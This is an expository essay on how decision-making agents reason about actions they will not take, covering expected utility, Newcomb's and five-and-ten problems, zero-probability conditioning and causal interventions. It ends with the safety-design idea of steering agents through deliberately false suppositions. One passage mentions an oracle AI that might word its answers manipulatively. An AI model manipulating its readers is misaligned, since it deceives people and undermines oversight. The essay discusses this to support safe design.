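# Counterfactual reasoning in agent foundations: agents that reason from impossible or nearly impossible events

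## Why an agent must reason about things that will not happen

Counterfactual reasoning is reasoning about what would happen if something false were true. People do it when they wonder how their day would have gone if they had caught an earlier train. Philosophers link it closely to choice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), a citizen votes for one candidate rather than another, and it is hard to see how the vote could be a choice unless the citizen could have voted the other way.

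Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that tries to define mathematically what it means for a system to hold beliefs, pursue goals and make decisions. A program that chooses among several actions will perform only one, but it must also reason counterfactually about the others, and nobody has a fully satisfactory account of how it should do that. The problem is easy to overlook in the standard theory of choice because it is contained in a single term of a formula.

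### Expected utility and the actions not taken

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Calculating the expected utility of each action requires a probability distribution and a utility function. The probability distribution assigns each possible state of the world a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers sum to one. In this example, rain has probability 0.6 and no rain has probability 0.4. The utility function assigns each outcome a number for how strongly the walker prefers it. Staying dry with free hands gets 10, staying dry while carrying an umbrella gets 5, and getting wet gets 0. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the action leads to it.

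- Take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leave it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

A walker who maximises expected utility takes the umbrella. Suppose the chance of rain stays at 0.6, but the utilities become 8 for staying dry without the umbrella, 4 for taking it and 2 for getting wet. The order of preference is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it at home. Changing such an agent's utilities can therefore change what it does, just as changing its probabilities can.

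Many agents observe something before they act. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, for instance "take the umbrella if the sky is grey, otherwise leave it". If there is nothing to observe, a policy is just an action. An agent can rank policies by expected utility, just as it ranks single actions. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that the difference between ranking policies and ranking actions matters when other parties can predict how the agent will respond to what it observes.

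The general formula, as Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write it (leaving out the agent's observations), is

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) · U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and U(o) is the utility of o. The expression a ↪ o means "if the agent did a, o would follow", and P(a ↪ o) is the probability of that conditional. Decision theories disagree mostly about how to interpret the arrow.

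Leaving the arrow out leads to bad advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in either case, and that he had therefore better not study. He ignores that studying would raise his chance of passing. To decide correctly, he has to compare what would follow if he studied with what would follow if he didn't, although only one of these will happen. The walker has to make the same kind of comparison. The 4 belongs to a walk without an umbrella that never takes place, but the 5 is a reason to act only when compared with the 4.

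A deterministic program's code and inputs completely determine its output. As Soares and Fallenstein point out, such a program will select exactly one action. To evaluate any other, it must somehow construct a world in which a deterministic program does something it does not in fact do. The options a person is still considering may reasonably seem open rather than contrary to fact, but that description is harder to apply to a program whose output is already settled.

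*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels and compare as many inputs as he likes. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, and which action she takes is a fact about that environment, so she has no function to feed inputs into. Because she can reason about the world and is part of it, she may also be able to work out what she will do before she has finished deciding. It is then strange for her to ask what would happen if she did something else.

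### Three kinds of supposition

An agent may have to suppose something that is improbable, has probability zero, or is logically impossible. Each case requires different mathematics.

Demski and Garrabrant give an example of an event that is merely improbable. An agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray, a fast particle from space, damaged its circuits. The usual tool is conditioning, which restricts the probability distribution to the cases where the supposition holds, then rescales it to sum to one. In symbols, P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A). This ratio is defined however small P(A) is, as long as it is above zero. Suppose the agent goes right once in a billion trips, and crashes nine tenths of the times it does. The probability of a crash given that it goes right is then 0.9. But this may be a poor figure to use in choosing a path,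 because it comes from cases where the agent is damaged and is weak evidence of how a healthy agent would fare on the right.

An agent cannot condition on an event of probability zero by the usual ratio, which becomes 0/0, so it needs some further rule to say what would follow from the event. The post *JFK was not assassinated prior probability zero events* concerns an agent whose initial distribution assigns probability zero to the assassination of President Kennedy. The assassination is a coherent event that actually happened, and its zero probability is a feature of the agent's distribution.

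Yudkowsky and Soares observe that there is no possible world in which 6288 + 1048 equals something other than 7336, and that the same kind of impossibility applies to claims about programs. If a decision function returns "cooperate" on a given input, it does so by logical necessity, so its returning "defect" on that input is as impossible as a different sum. A conditional that starts from such an impossibility is a logical counterfactual. Describing the imagined world more carefully does not help, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement. Still, mathematicians seem able to reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

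These categories overlap, and which one a supposition belongs to depends partly on the reasoner. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth probability one, so for an ideal reasoner every logical impossibility also has probability zero. A reasoner with limited time may not have finished the addition, and so may still give 7346 some probability. An action the agent doesn't take can belong to any of the categories. It is improbable if the hardware might misfire, it has probability zero if the agent is certain of what it will do, and it is logically impossible if the supposition is that the agent's program returns a different output on the same input.

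### The five-and-ten problem

In the simplest test case, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about how much money it gets. It should take the $10.

In Demski and Garrabrant's formal version, the agent is a program, A(), that outputs 5 or 10. The universe is another program, U(), that outputs 10 if A() outputs 10, and 5 if A() outputs 5. Each program can refer to the other's source code, so the agent can reason about the universe and about itself. The task is to write A() as a general procedure that compares actions and chooses the $10 because it is better.

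Self-knowledge makes it hard for an agent to reason about actions it will not take. An agent that is certain it will take the $10 cannot condition on taking the $5, because it assigns that action probability zero. Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that searches for proofs about the consequences of its actions, proves that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and takes the $5.

The choice between $5 and $10 illustrates a worry that standard methods of reasoning can fail even when everything about the world is known and the decision is about as simple as a decision can be. People have no such trouble. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might say, if asked about the $5, "I'd have to be blind!" That is an odd prediction, but it does no harm, because she still takes the $10. A formal agent can instead take the $5 and make absurd predictions about the $10 that keep it from ever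 changing its mind.

### Newcomb's problem

Everyone agrees on the answer to the five-and-ten problem, but people disagree about Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

An agent faces two boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000, and the opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already forecast the agent's choice and left. She put the million in the opaque box if and only if she forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

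| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Treat dollars as utility, and read "99% accurate" as meaning that the forecast is right with probability 0.99 whichever choice the agent makes. An agent that conditions on its own action then gets:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
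- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Conditional on the agent's choice, one-boxing has a much higher expected payoff than two-boxing. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so the predictor need not be nearly infallible.

Now hold the prediction fixed. The predictor has gone, and nothing the agent does at this stage can change what is in the box. Let p be the probability that the box is full, the same p for both actions:

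- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000, whatever p is. Both calculations use the same utilities and the same facts about the predictor. They differ in whether they interpret the arrow as what the agent's action would indicate about the box or as what the action would cause. This difference didn't show in the umbrella example because carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor gives evidence of it, so both interpretations yield 5 and 4.

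Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers generally leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. Defenders of two-boxing reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that each one-boxer would have left with $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

Predicting what a computer program will do takes no special powers, because anyone who has the code can study it or run it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers. In this game, each side does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If the programmers can forecast the agent's move with 90% accuracy, the agent faces a Newcomb-like problem.

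### Choosing well, and steering

In both problems, an agent trying to choose well wants its counterfactuals to be right, in whatever sense counterfactuals can be right, because a wrong one may cost it $5 or $1 million.

Designers of AI systems can also use such reasoning to steer an agent, by having it act on a supposition that they know to be false, or very nearly so. For example, the designers of an oracle, an AI system whose only actions are answers to questions, might want it to choose each answer as though nobody would read it, so that it has no reason to word the answer in a manipulative way. People will read nearly all the answers, and the oracle may know this, as long as it behaves as if the rare unread case were the only one. The supposition does not have to be true, but the designers need to be able to predict how the agent will behave under it, and they need it not to affect decisions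 it was not meant to affect.

There are five main positions on how to handle events that will not happen. In the first, the agent conditions on its own action, treating it as evidence and inferring what tends to accompany it. In the second, the agent intervenes. It sets the action in a model of what causes what, cuts the action's links to its usual causes, and follows only the effects. In the third, the agent supposes something logically impossible, that its own program returned a different output, and lets everything that depends on that output change as well, including a prediction made yesterday. In the fourth, the agent chooses without using counterfactuals about its own action. The fifth is mainly a proposal for steering an agent. It leaves the agent's probabilities accurate and changes what the agent values, so that only the improbable case affects what it does.

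## Conditioning on the event, and what to do when its probability is zero

Conditioning is attractive because it needs almost nothing an agent does not already have. An agent that maximises expected utility has a probability distribution over the world, and if it counts itself as part of the world, that distribution covers its own actions. To work out how likely B would be if it did A, the agent conditions on A, using P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

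Replacing the arrow in the expected utility formula with this ratio gives evidential decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein cite the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for the idea. The only other requirements they mention are a set of available actions and a way to express "the agent takes this action" as an event for each action.

Suppose the student who argued himself out of studying assigns probability 0.54 to studying and passing, 0.06 to studying and failing, 0.16 to passing without studying and 0.24 to failing without studying. His chance of passing is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.9 if he studies and 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.24) = 0.4 if he doesn't. He can conclude from these four probabilities that he should probably study, without needing a theory of how studying affects exams.

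We can also check these figures against experience. If students like him pass nine times in ten when they study, the 0.9 is right. A Bayesian agent already conditions whenever it learns something, so its designer can use one operation for both learning and deciding. Anyone who proposes a more elaborate kind of counterfactual has to explain why conditioning isn't good enough.

### When the agent knows what it will do

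If the student becomes certain that he won't study, his chance of passing if he studies becomes 0/0.

The student's other beliefs don't determine the missing value of P(B | A). Multiplying out the ratio gives P(A and B) = P(B | A) × P(A), and when P(A) is zero, this equation holds for any value of P(B | A). A 90% chance of passing is consistent with everything else the student believes, and so is a 0% chance.

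Soares and Fallenstein point out that, given a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic program in a deterministic environment, every action but one has probability zero. An agent that knows itself better can therefore evaluate fewer actions by conditioning on them.

Economists ran into the same difficulty in game theory, where a player's plan has to cover moves that the player is sure nobody will make. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, note that the standard theory treats all options as equally good given an event of probability zero. Under that theory, a shopkeeper who is certain there will never be a fire has no reason to prefer a shop with a free fire extinguisher to the same shop without one. Forbidding zero probabilities would solve the problem, but they consider that too restrictive, because the theory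 could then no longer describe equilibria in which each player settles on a single move.

### Exploration and trembling hands

The simplest repair is exploration: the agent takes every action with at least a small probability, whatever it thinks best, so it is never certain which action it will take. Suppose an agent facing the two bills takes the $10 with probability 0.99 and the $5 with probability 0.01. The probability that it takes the $5 and ends up with $5 is 0.01, so the probability of ending up with $5 given that it takes the $5 is 0.01 / 0.01 = 1, and the agent values the smaller bill correctly. Exploration lowers its expected winnings from $10 to $9.95 per choice. It would do much more harm if one of the available actions were to drive off a cliff.

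Game theorists use a similar device, the "trembling hand" (Selten 1975, *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*). It assumes that players occasionally make mistakes and know that they do (Weibull 2015, *Lecture 4*).

To see what trembles do, suppose an established shop threatens a price war if a rival opens across the street. The established shop gets 2 if the rival stays away, 1 if it tolerates a rival that opens, and 0 in a price war. The rival gets 0 if it stays away, 1 if it opens and is tolerated, and −1 in a price war. If the rival believes the threat, it stays away. Planning to fight then does not lower the established shop's payoff, because it gets 2 whether it plans to fight or to tolerate.

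If the rival opens by mistake with probability 0.01, planning to fight gives 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 0 = 1.98, and planning to tolerate gives 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.99. Tolerating is better for any chance of a mistake above zero, however small. Selten's theory accepts an equilibrium only if it is the limit of equilibria with smaller and smaller trembles, so it rules out the empty threat.

Exploration is easier to justify when the agent can learn from it. A gambler choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts may learn something by trying a machine that looks bad. An agent that already knows what both bills are worth has nothing to learn, and it randomises only to keep a denominator above zero. Soares and Fallenstein call induced uncertainty of this sort a partial remedy and find it unsatisfactory. Some researchers would rather use the uncertainty an agent naturally has while it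 is still deliberating and might yet find a good argument for any of its options. That sounds more like what people do, but it requires a formal account of unfinished reasoning, and it stops helping once the agent has decided.

### Keeping the zeros and changing the mathematics

Another approach is to let the agent be certain that an event won't happen, and to extend probability theory so that it can still condition on that event. *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* (Halpern, 2010) compares three ways of doing this. An example from Blume and colleagues illustrates all three. A die normally lands on one of its 6 faces, but it could conceivably land on one of its 12 edges or 8 corners. A gambler might think an edge infinitely less likely than a face, and a corner infinitely less likely than an edge.

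The philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti took conditional probability as basic. In the ordinary theory, P(B | A) comes from dividing one probability by another. In theirs, P(B | A) is a number in its own right, and the plain probability of B is just its probability given that anything at all happens. Halpern gives three rules for these numbers, which he credits essentially to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi:

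- The probability of A given A is 1.
- For any fixed A, the numbers P(B | A) add up as ordinary probabilities do.
- If V is part of X and X is part of U, then P(V | U) = P(V | X) × P(X | U).

The gambler can now give probability zero to landing on an edge and still hold that, if the die lands on an edge, each edge has probability 1/12. The multiplication rule also connects some of her suppositions to one another. If she is sure that a die resting on an edge or a corner would be on an edge, then each edge must also have probability 1/12 given "edge or corner". But the rule can't connect these conditional probabilities to her beliefs about normal throws, because there it only requires that zero equal the conditional probability times zero.

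Rényi's version also covers some cases that ordinary distributions can't, such as picking a whole number at random with all numbers equally likely. Each number has probability zero, but given that the number is 1, 2 or 3, each of those has probability 1/3.

Blume and colleagues instead give the gambler an ordered list of distributions, which they call a lexicographic probability system. Her main distribution gives each face 1/6. A backup gives each edge 1/12, and a further backup gives each corner 1/8. To condition on an event, she discards every distribution that gives it probability zero and conditions the others as usual. If she supposes that the die is not on a face, she discards the main distribution, and each edge then has probability 1/12. Halpern suggests thinking of the list as a series of hypotheses about how the world works, with the agent adopting each one only when it has to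 abandon those before it.

The gambler chooses between bets by comparing their expected payoffs under the main distribution, and consults a backup only to break a tie. Suppose one bet pays $1 if the die lands on face one, and a second pays $1 if it lands on face two or on any edge. Under the main distribution, each is worth a sixth of a dollar. Under the backup for edges, the first is worth nothing and the second is worth $1, so she takes the second. Any increase in the first bet's prize, even to $1.01, makes her switch, so no prize for face one leaves her indifferent between the two.

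The remaining method adds new numbers. An infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. If ε is an infinitesimal, the gambler can give each face (1 − ε − ε²)/6, each edge ε/12 and each corner ε²/8, and the probabilities sum to one. The ratio formula now works without any change. Given that the die is not on a face, the probability of a particular edge is

(ε/12) / (ε + ε²) = 1 / (12(1 + ε))

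and the nearest real number to this is 1/12. For an agent, this looks like exploration at no cost. If it takes the $5 bill with probability ε, its expected loss is 5ε dollars, which is less than any real amount of money. No machine can act at random with infinitesimal frequency, though, so the infinitesimal can appear in the agent's calculations but not in its behaviour.

### How far the repairs agree

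When there are finitely many outcomes, these methods are closely related. Halpern proves that Popper's conditional probabilities correspond one-to-one to lists in which no outcome has positive probability in more than one distribution. The gambler's list for the die is an example. If the distributions may overlap, lists correspond to infinitesimal probabilities, in the sense that a list and its counterpart rank all bets in the same order.

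Infinitesimal differences in probability can affect choices. Suppose someone gives heads a probability of 1/2 + ε and tails 1/2 − ε, where ε is a positive infinitesimal. She would rather have $1 on heads than $1 on tails, but she would take $1.01 on tails over either. Popper's conditional probabilities are real numbers, so they assign 1/2 to each side and can't represent her preference for heads when the stakes are equal. The philosopher Vann McGee concluded in 1994 that Popper's approach and infinitesimals "amount to the same thing". Halpern disagrees, because the correspondence between them ignores these infinitesimal differences.

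This also affects whether anyone could tell from a person's choices that her list has no overlaps. Blume and colleagues gave conditions on preferences that guarantee this, but one of them comes close to assuming the result. *Lexicographic probabilities and robustness* (Petri, 2020) uses a more natural condition. If someone prefers one option to another, the two must differ in some state where small changes to their payoffs would not reverse the preference. The woman betting on the coin fails this test because a one-cent change in either direction reverses her preference. The gambler who prefers the bet with edges passes because she still prefers it after a small change to what it pays on an edge.

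The methods differ more when there are infinitely many outcomes. Infinitesimal probabilities can represent beliefs that no list can, such as the belief that all whole numbers are equally likely. A backup distribution for that belief would have to give every whole number the same positive probability, and enough of these would sum to more than one. Lists and Popper's conditional probabilities still correspond if the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events must add up to the probability that one of them happens. A random choice among equally likely whole numbers violates that requirement, since each number has probability zero but some number is certain to come up.

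These methods guarantee that a conditional probability exists, but they don't determine which one is right. For an agent choosing what to do, that matters more than the differences between the methods. Halpern gives a second way of conditioning on a random whole number, which satisfies the same rules. In this version, given any finite set of numbers, the largest is certain to be the one picked, so if the number is 1, 2 or 3, it is 3. The two versions agree on every unconditional probability but differ on probabilities conditional on events of probability zero, and the rules give no reason to prefer either.

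The same thing can happen with the two bills. An agent might be certain that it will take the $5, while its backup distribution has it taking the $10 and finding that the bill is a worthless counterfeit. It conditions on taking the $10, gets an expected utility of zero, and takes the $5, just as it was certain it would. Its probabilities are coherent and its arithmetic is correct. As Demski and Garrabrant warn, an agent that avoids an action for such a reason may never get the feedback that would correct the error.

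### Approaching zero from different directions

One way to try to condition on an event of probability zero is to condition on a slightly larger event of positive probability, then take the limit as that event shrinks to the original. The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox shows that this limit can depend on how the larger event shrinks.

Suppose a meteorite hits a spherical planet at random, with the chance of hitting any region proportional to the region's area. If it lands on a particular circle through both poles, what is the probability that it landed within 30 degrees of the equator? A circle has no area, so the ratio formula gives 0/0.

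One approach is to take a strip of equal width all the way round the circle and narrow it. Equal lengths of the circle then count equally, and the parts within 30 degrees of the equator make up 120 of its 360 degrees, so the answer is 1/3. Another approach is to take all the points whose longitude is within a degree of the circle's and narrow that range. This region is widest at the equator and tapers to nothing at the poles, because lines of longitude converge there. Half of its area lies within 30 degrees of the equator, as with the whole sphere, so the answer is 1/2.

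Both calculations are correct, and both end with the same circle. Kolmogorov concluded that conditioning on an isolated event of probability zero makes no sense. One has to specify the family of events it belongs to, such as "the meteorite's longitude is x" for each value of x. An agent has a similar choice, because there may be several ways it could come to do something it is certain not to do.

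### The faulty bridge

Soares and Fallenstein's deeper objection is that conditioning can mislead an agent even when the probability is well above zero. In their version of the cosmic-ray case, the agent normally takes an inferior action and takes the best one only when it is damaged, in which case it would also pay for a reset. Say that the best action is worth 10, the inferior one 6, and a reset costs 5. Conditioning then gives the best action a value of 10 − 5 = 5, so the agent chooses the inferior one. They conclude that the real problem is the unusual causes that a rare action may have, rather than the undefined ratio. Conditioning on the action brings those causes into the supposition, where they don't belong.

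An invented example shows how large the error can be. An agent crosses a certain bridge only when it has an internal fault, which happens with probability 0.001. With the fault, a crossing fails 90% of the time. Without it, a crossing would fail 1% of the time. Every crossing in the agent's distribution involves the fault, so

P(failure | crossing) = (0.001 × 0.9) / 0.001 = 0.9

If the agent simply decided to cross, it would still have the fault only one time in a thousand. Its chance of failure would be

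0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.01089

or about 1.1%, which is the figure that an intervention in a causal model gives. Conditioning overstates the danger more than eighty times over. If getting across is worth 100, failing is worth 0 and staying put is worth 50, the agent values crossing at 10 and stays where it is. Crossing by choice would have been worth about 99.

Checking the prediction against experience doesn't reveal the problem. An observer who recorded every crossing would find that nine in ten failed, so the agent's 90% estimate is accurate for the crossings that actually take place, even though it is a bad guide to whether the agent should cross.

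Giving the agent more knowledge about itself does not fix conditioning in this case. Soares and Fallenstein mention the philosopher Ellery Eells, who argued that enough self-knowledge usually stops an evidential agent from acting on misleading correlations. Suppose the agent runs a diagnostic and learns that it has no fault. It now needs the probability of failure given that it crosses without a fault. But it never crosses without a fault, so this event has probability zero, and the diagnostic has replaced a misleading probability with an undefined one, again 0/0.

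Enough exploration can help here. Suppose the agent also crosses at random with some fixed probability, independently of the fault. Conditioning on "I cross" then mixes faulty crossings with exploratory ones.

| Probability of a random crossing | Failure rate predicted by conditioning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 45.5% |
| 0.01 | 9.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 1.1% |

To get close to the right figure, the agent has to explore much more often than it malfunctions. A designer who keeps exploration rare to limit losses may get a well-defined answer that is still badly wrong. The same problem arises with infinitesimal probabilities. If the fault has probability ε and a random crossing has probability ε², conditioning gives 90%, but swapping the two probabilities gives 1%. As with the meteorite, the answer depends on how the probability of crossing goes to zero.

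The agent can do better if it knows which crossings are random and conditions only on those. This gives 1.089% however rarely the agent explores, because the random draw is unrelated to the fault. The method is a small randomised experiment, which works by separating the action from its usual causes.

In other problems that separation does harm. Suppose a predictor in Newcomb's problem can forecast an agent's considered choice but can't tell when it will explore. If the agent normally takes both boxes, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. On the rare occasions when the agent takes only the opaque box at random, it gets nothing, and conditioning on those occasions teaches it that one-boxing doesn't pay. An agent that one-boxed on purpose would have found the million. (The Troll Bridge problem adds a further twist, since there a troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad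 reason.)

### An environment for testing counterfactuals

One suggestion is to have the agent explore early, while it is still unsure what it will do, so that a predictor treats the exploratory choice like any other. This idea comes from work on logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as computation continues. The agent explores at an early stage of the calculation, but by a later stage it has worked out which action it will take, and the other actions again have negligible probability.

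A proposed test environment reproduces this difficulty in a simpler form. For each available action, the agent outputs a probability distribution over the utility it would get. The environment usually carries out the action with the highest expected utility under these distributions, but in a small fraction of cases it carries out an exploratory action instead.

The agent has two inputs, a prior and an observation. The prior is a distribution that accurately describes the whole situation, including the agent's own behaviour. Because that behaviour depends on the prior, the definition requires a fixed point, which is a prior that leads to exactly the behaviour it describes. The observation may carry any information about the world, and in the most interesting cases it also reveals whether the environment is about to explore.

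An agent does well if it gets high utility and its distribution for the action it takes is close to the true one. Nothing directly checks its distributions for the other actions, so an error in those shows up only when it leads the agent to miss a better option.

Suppose $10 is equally likely to be in a left or a right box, and the observation reveals both where the money is and whether exploration will occur. An agent could ignore the observation and compute its conditional probabilities from the prior. These are well defined because exploration gives each box a positive probability of being chosen. The resulting estimate of $5 for each box is accurate on average, but the agent finds the money only half the time.

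An agent that updates on the observation learns that the money is on the left and that there will be no exploration. If it knows itself well enough to predict that it will open the left box, opening the right box now has probability zero, and the agent cannot use the ratio formula to work out what it would find there. In this example, it could use the information about the money and ignore the information about exploration. In the general environment, an observation may not separate into parts that the agent can use or ignore in this way. The proposal does not include an agent that does well in every case, and such an agent would need something other than the ratio formula to evaluate actions it knows it won't take.

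## Setting the event by hand in a causal model

Conditioning ignores how an event comes about, which is why it misleads the agent at the faulty bridge. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013) illustrates the problem with a barometer. A low reading is evidence of a coming storm, but not if someone forced the needle down. Conditioning on the reading gives the same forecast in both cases. To tell them apart, an agent needs a model of what causes what.

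### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The parents of a variable X are the variables with arrows into X, and its descendants are all the variables you can reach by following arrows out of X. The arrows never form a loop. Each variable has an equation that determines its value from its parents and from random background factors whose causes are not included in the model.

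The faulty bridge needs three variables: the fault (probability 0.001), the crossing, which happens exactly when the agent has the fault, and failure (probability 0.9 for a crossing with the fault, 0.01 for one without). Arrows run from the fault to the crossing, from the fault to failure, and from the crossing to failure. The probability of any complete course of events is a product with one factor per variable:

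P(fault, crossing, failure) = P(fault) × P(crossing | fault) × P(failure | fault, crossing)

Intervening on the crossing, which Pearl writes as do(crossing), means replacing its equation with "the agent crosses". This removes the arrow from the fault to the crossing and drops the middle factor from the product. The other two factors don't change, so the fault still has a one-in-a-thousand probability.

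This procedure assumes that each equation describes a separate mechanism, which keeps working the same way when somebody overrides another. Pearl calls such equations autonomous in *Causal inference in statistics*. The assumption can fail. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) warns that forcing a patient to take a drug against his religious objections may affect his recovery differently from simply assigning it to him. A model that leaves out such a side effect will give the wrong answer.

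### The adjustment formula

Suppose that x is the action, y is the outcome, and z stands for the values of the action's parents. An intervention on x does not change how common each z is. Nor does it change how y responds to x and z together. In the altered model z no longer influences x, so the probability of y is an average over the values of z, each weighted by its ordinary probability:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z)

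This is the adjustment formula. Ordinary conditioning averages the same quantities but weights them by P(z | x), which is how common each z is among the cases where x happens.

The weights can reverse a conclusion. In one of the textbook's examples, 87 men and 263 women take a drug, while 270 men and 80 women do not. Among the men, 93% recover with the drug and 87% without it. Among the women, 73% recover with it and 69% without it. When the sexes are pooled, 78% recover with the drug and 83% without it, so the drug looks harmful. This happens because women recover less often and make up three quarters of those who take the drug. The adjustment formula weights each sex by its share of all 700 patients, which gives recovery rates of 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without it.

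At the bridge, the only parent of the crossing is the fault, so

P(failure | do(crossing)) = 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.01089

or about 1.1%, as before. Conditioning gave 90% because it put all the weight on the 0.9.

### Supposing something that has no probability

This calculation doesn't use the probability that the agent crosses. An agent can be certain that it will stay put and still work out what would happen if it crossed, because the intervention deletes the equation that made it certain. It doesn't have to act at random with some small probability, keep a backup distribution or use infinitesimals.

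The best argument for intervention is that it works however improbable an event was in the original model, because Pearl defines P(y | do(x)) as the probability of y in the altered model. The agent only needs to know the remaining mechanisms. Engineers routinely use a circuit diagram this way to work out what would happen if someone connected a battery across two points that nobody has ever connected. As Pearl points out, the designer does not have to list every such action in advance.

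Intervention also deals with Soares and Fallenstein's objection that a rare action may have unusual causes. When the agent supposes that it crosses, it does not suppose that something has gone wrong with itself, so the answer is 1.1% however often the agent explores.

### Actions missing from the data

The calculation used a 1% failure rate for crossings without the fault. An agent that never makes such a crossing cannot estimate this rate from its own history.

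The gap is visible if we multiply and divide each term of the adjustment formula by P(x | z):

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(x, y, z) / P(x | z)

Without the fault, the agent crosses with probability zero, so that term becomes 0/0. The drug study avoided the problem because it included both men and women who took the drug and both men and women who did not. Statisticians often assume that such zero probabilities don't arise. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), for example, assumes in a footnote whatever positive probabilities the calculations require.

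Let q be the unknown failure rate for crossings without the fault. The probability of failure under the intervention is 0.0009 + 0.999q, which is 0.09% if q is zero and 99.99% if q is one. With the payoffs used earlier (100 for getting across, 0 for failing and 50 for staying put), the agent should cross only if q is below about one half. A million recorded trips would not help the agent estimate q, because none would include a crossing without the fault.

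The number has to come from another source, such as load tests, the physics of bridges or the records of other vehicles. Using any of these assumes that what held there also holds for this agent on this bridge. The agent could also explore, which has a downside but tests the mechanism directly. Intervention still helps, because it replaces a question about the agent's beliefs about itself with a question about bridges, which is easier to investigate.

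### Twin networks

An agent may also have facts about the particular case. Suppose Ann and Bob are both absent from tonight's party. In the past, Bob has attended 90% of the parties that Ann went to and stayed away from 90% of those she missed. How likely is it that he would be here tonight if she were? *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013) shows that these percentages do not settle the question. If Bob sometimes misses a party because he is ill or has a paper to finish, the answer is 90%. If the only reason is that he is sometimes angry with Ann and then does the opposite of what she does, the answer is 100%. With Ann absent, an angry Bob would have come tonight, so he must not be angry and would have come if she had.

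A twin network is a way of doing this calculation:

1. Draw the causal graph twice, once for the actual world and once for the counterfactual one.
2. Connect both copies to the same background factors.
3. In the counterfactual copy, cut the arrows into the variable being changed and set its value.
4. Condition on the known facts in the actual copy, which updates the background factors, and work out the result in the counterfactual copy.

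Both worlds use the same background factors because these represent the mechanisms that govern both, as *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022) explains.

Bob's background factor can take four values: he always goes, he never goes, he does what Ann does, or he does the opposite. Both are absent tonight, so he either never goes or does what Ann does. If t is the probability that he always goes, the two percentages imply a probability of t that he never goes and 0.9 − t that he does what Ann does. The chance that he would have come with Ann is therefore (0.9 − t) / 0.9. Since t can be anything from 0 to 0.1, the percentages alone place the answer between 89% and 100%.

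At the bridge, an agent that is certain it will not cross can infer that it has no fault. In a twin network, the absence of a fault carries over to the counterfactual world, so the chance that a crossing would fail is 1% rather than 1.089%. The conditioning agent got 0/0 when it learned the same information from a diagnostic, but here the information improves the estimate, provided the agent knows the 1% from some other source.

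The twin graph duplicates even variables that the supposition cannot affect, such as the fault, so two nodes may stand for one quantity. Shpitser and Pearl discuss this in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012), along with the restriction to two worlds, which they remove by adding more copies of the graph. *Teleporter Theory* (2024) gives a case in which someone reading the twin graph would wrongly conclude that two independent variables are related. An agent avoids these problems if it calculates directly from the equations instead of reading the graph.

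### Planning in an altered world

Besides helping an agent make correct predictions, altered models can help designers steer its behavior. For example, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar et al., 2019) uses a twin network to represent an oracle that is rewarded as if nobody read its answers.

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) turns this into a general design method. His agents learn an accurate model of the world, then plan in a version of it that their designers have deliberately made inaccurate. He calls the two settings the learning world and the planning world.

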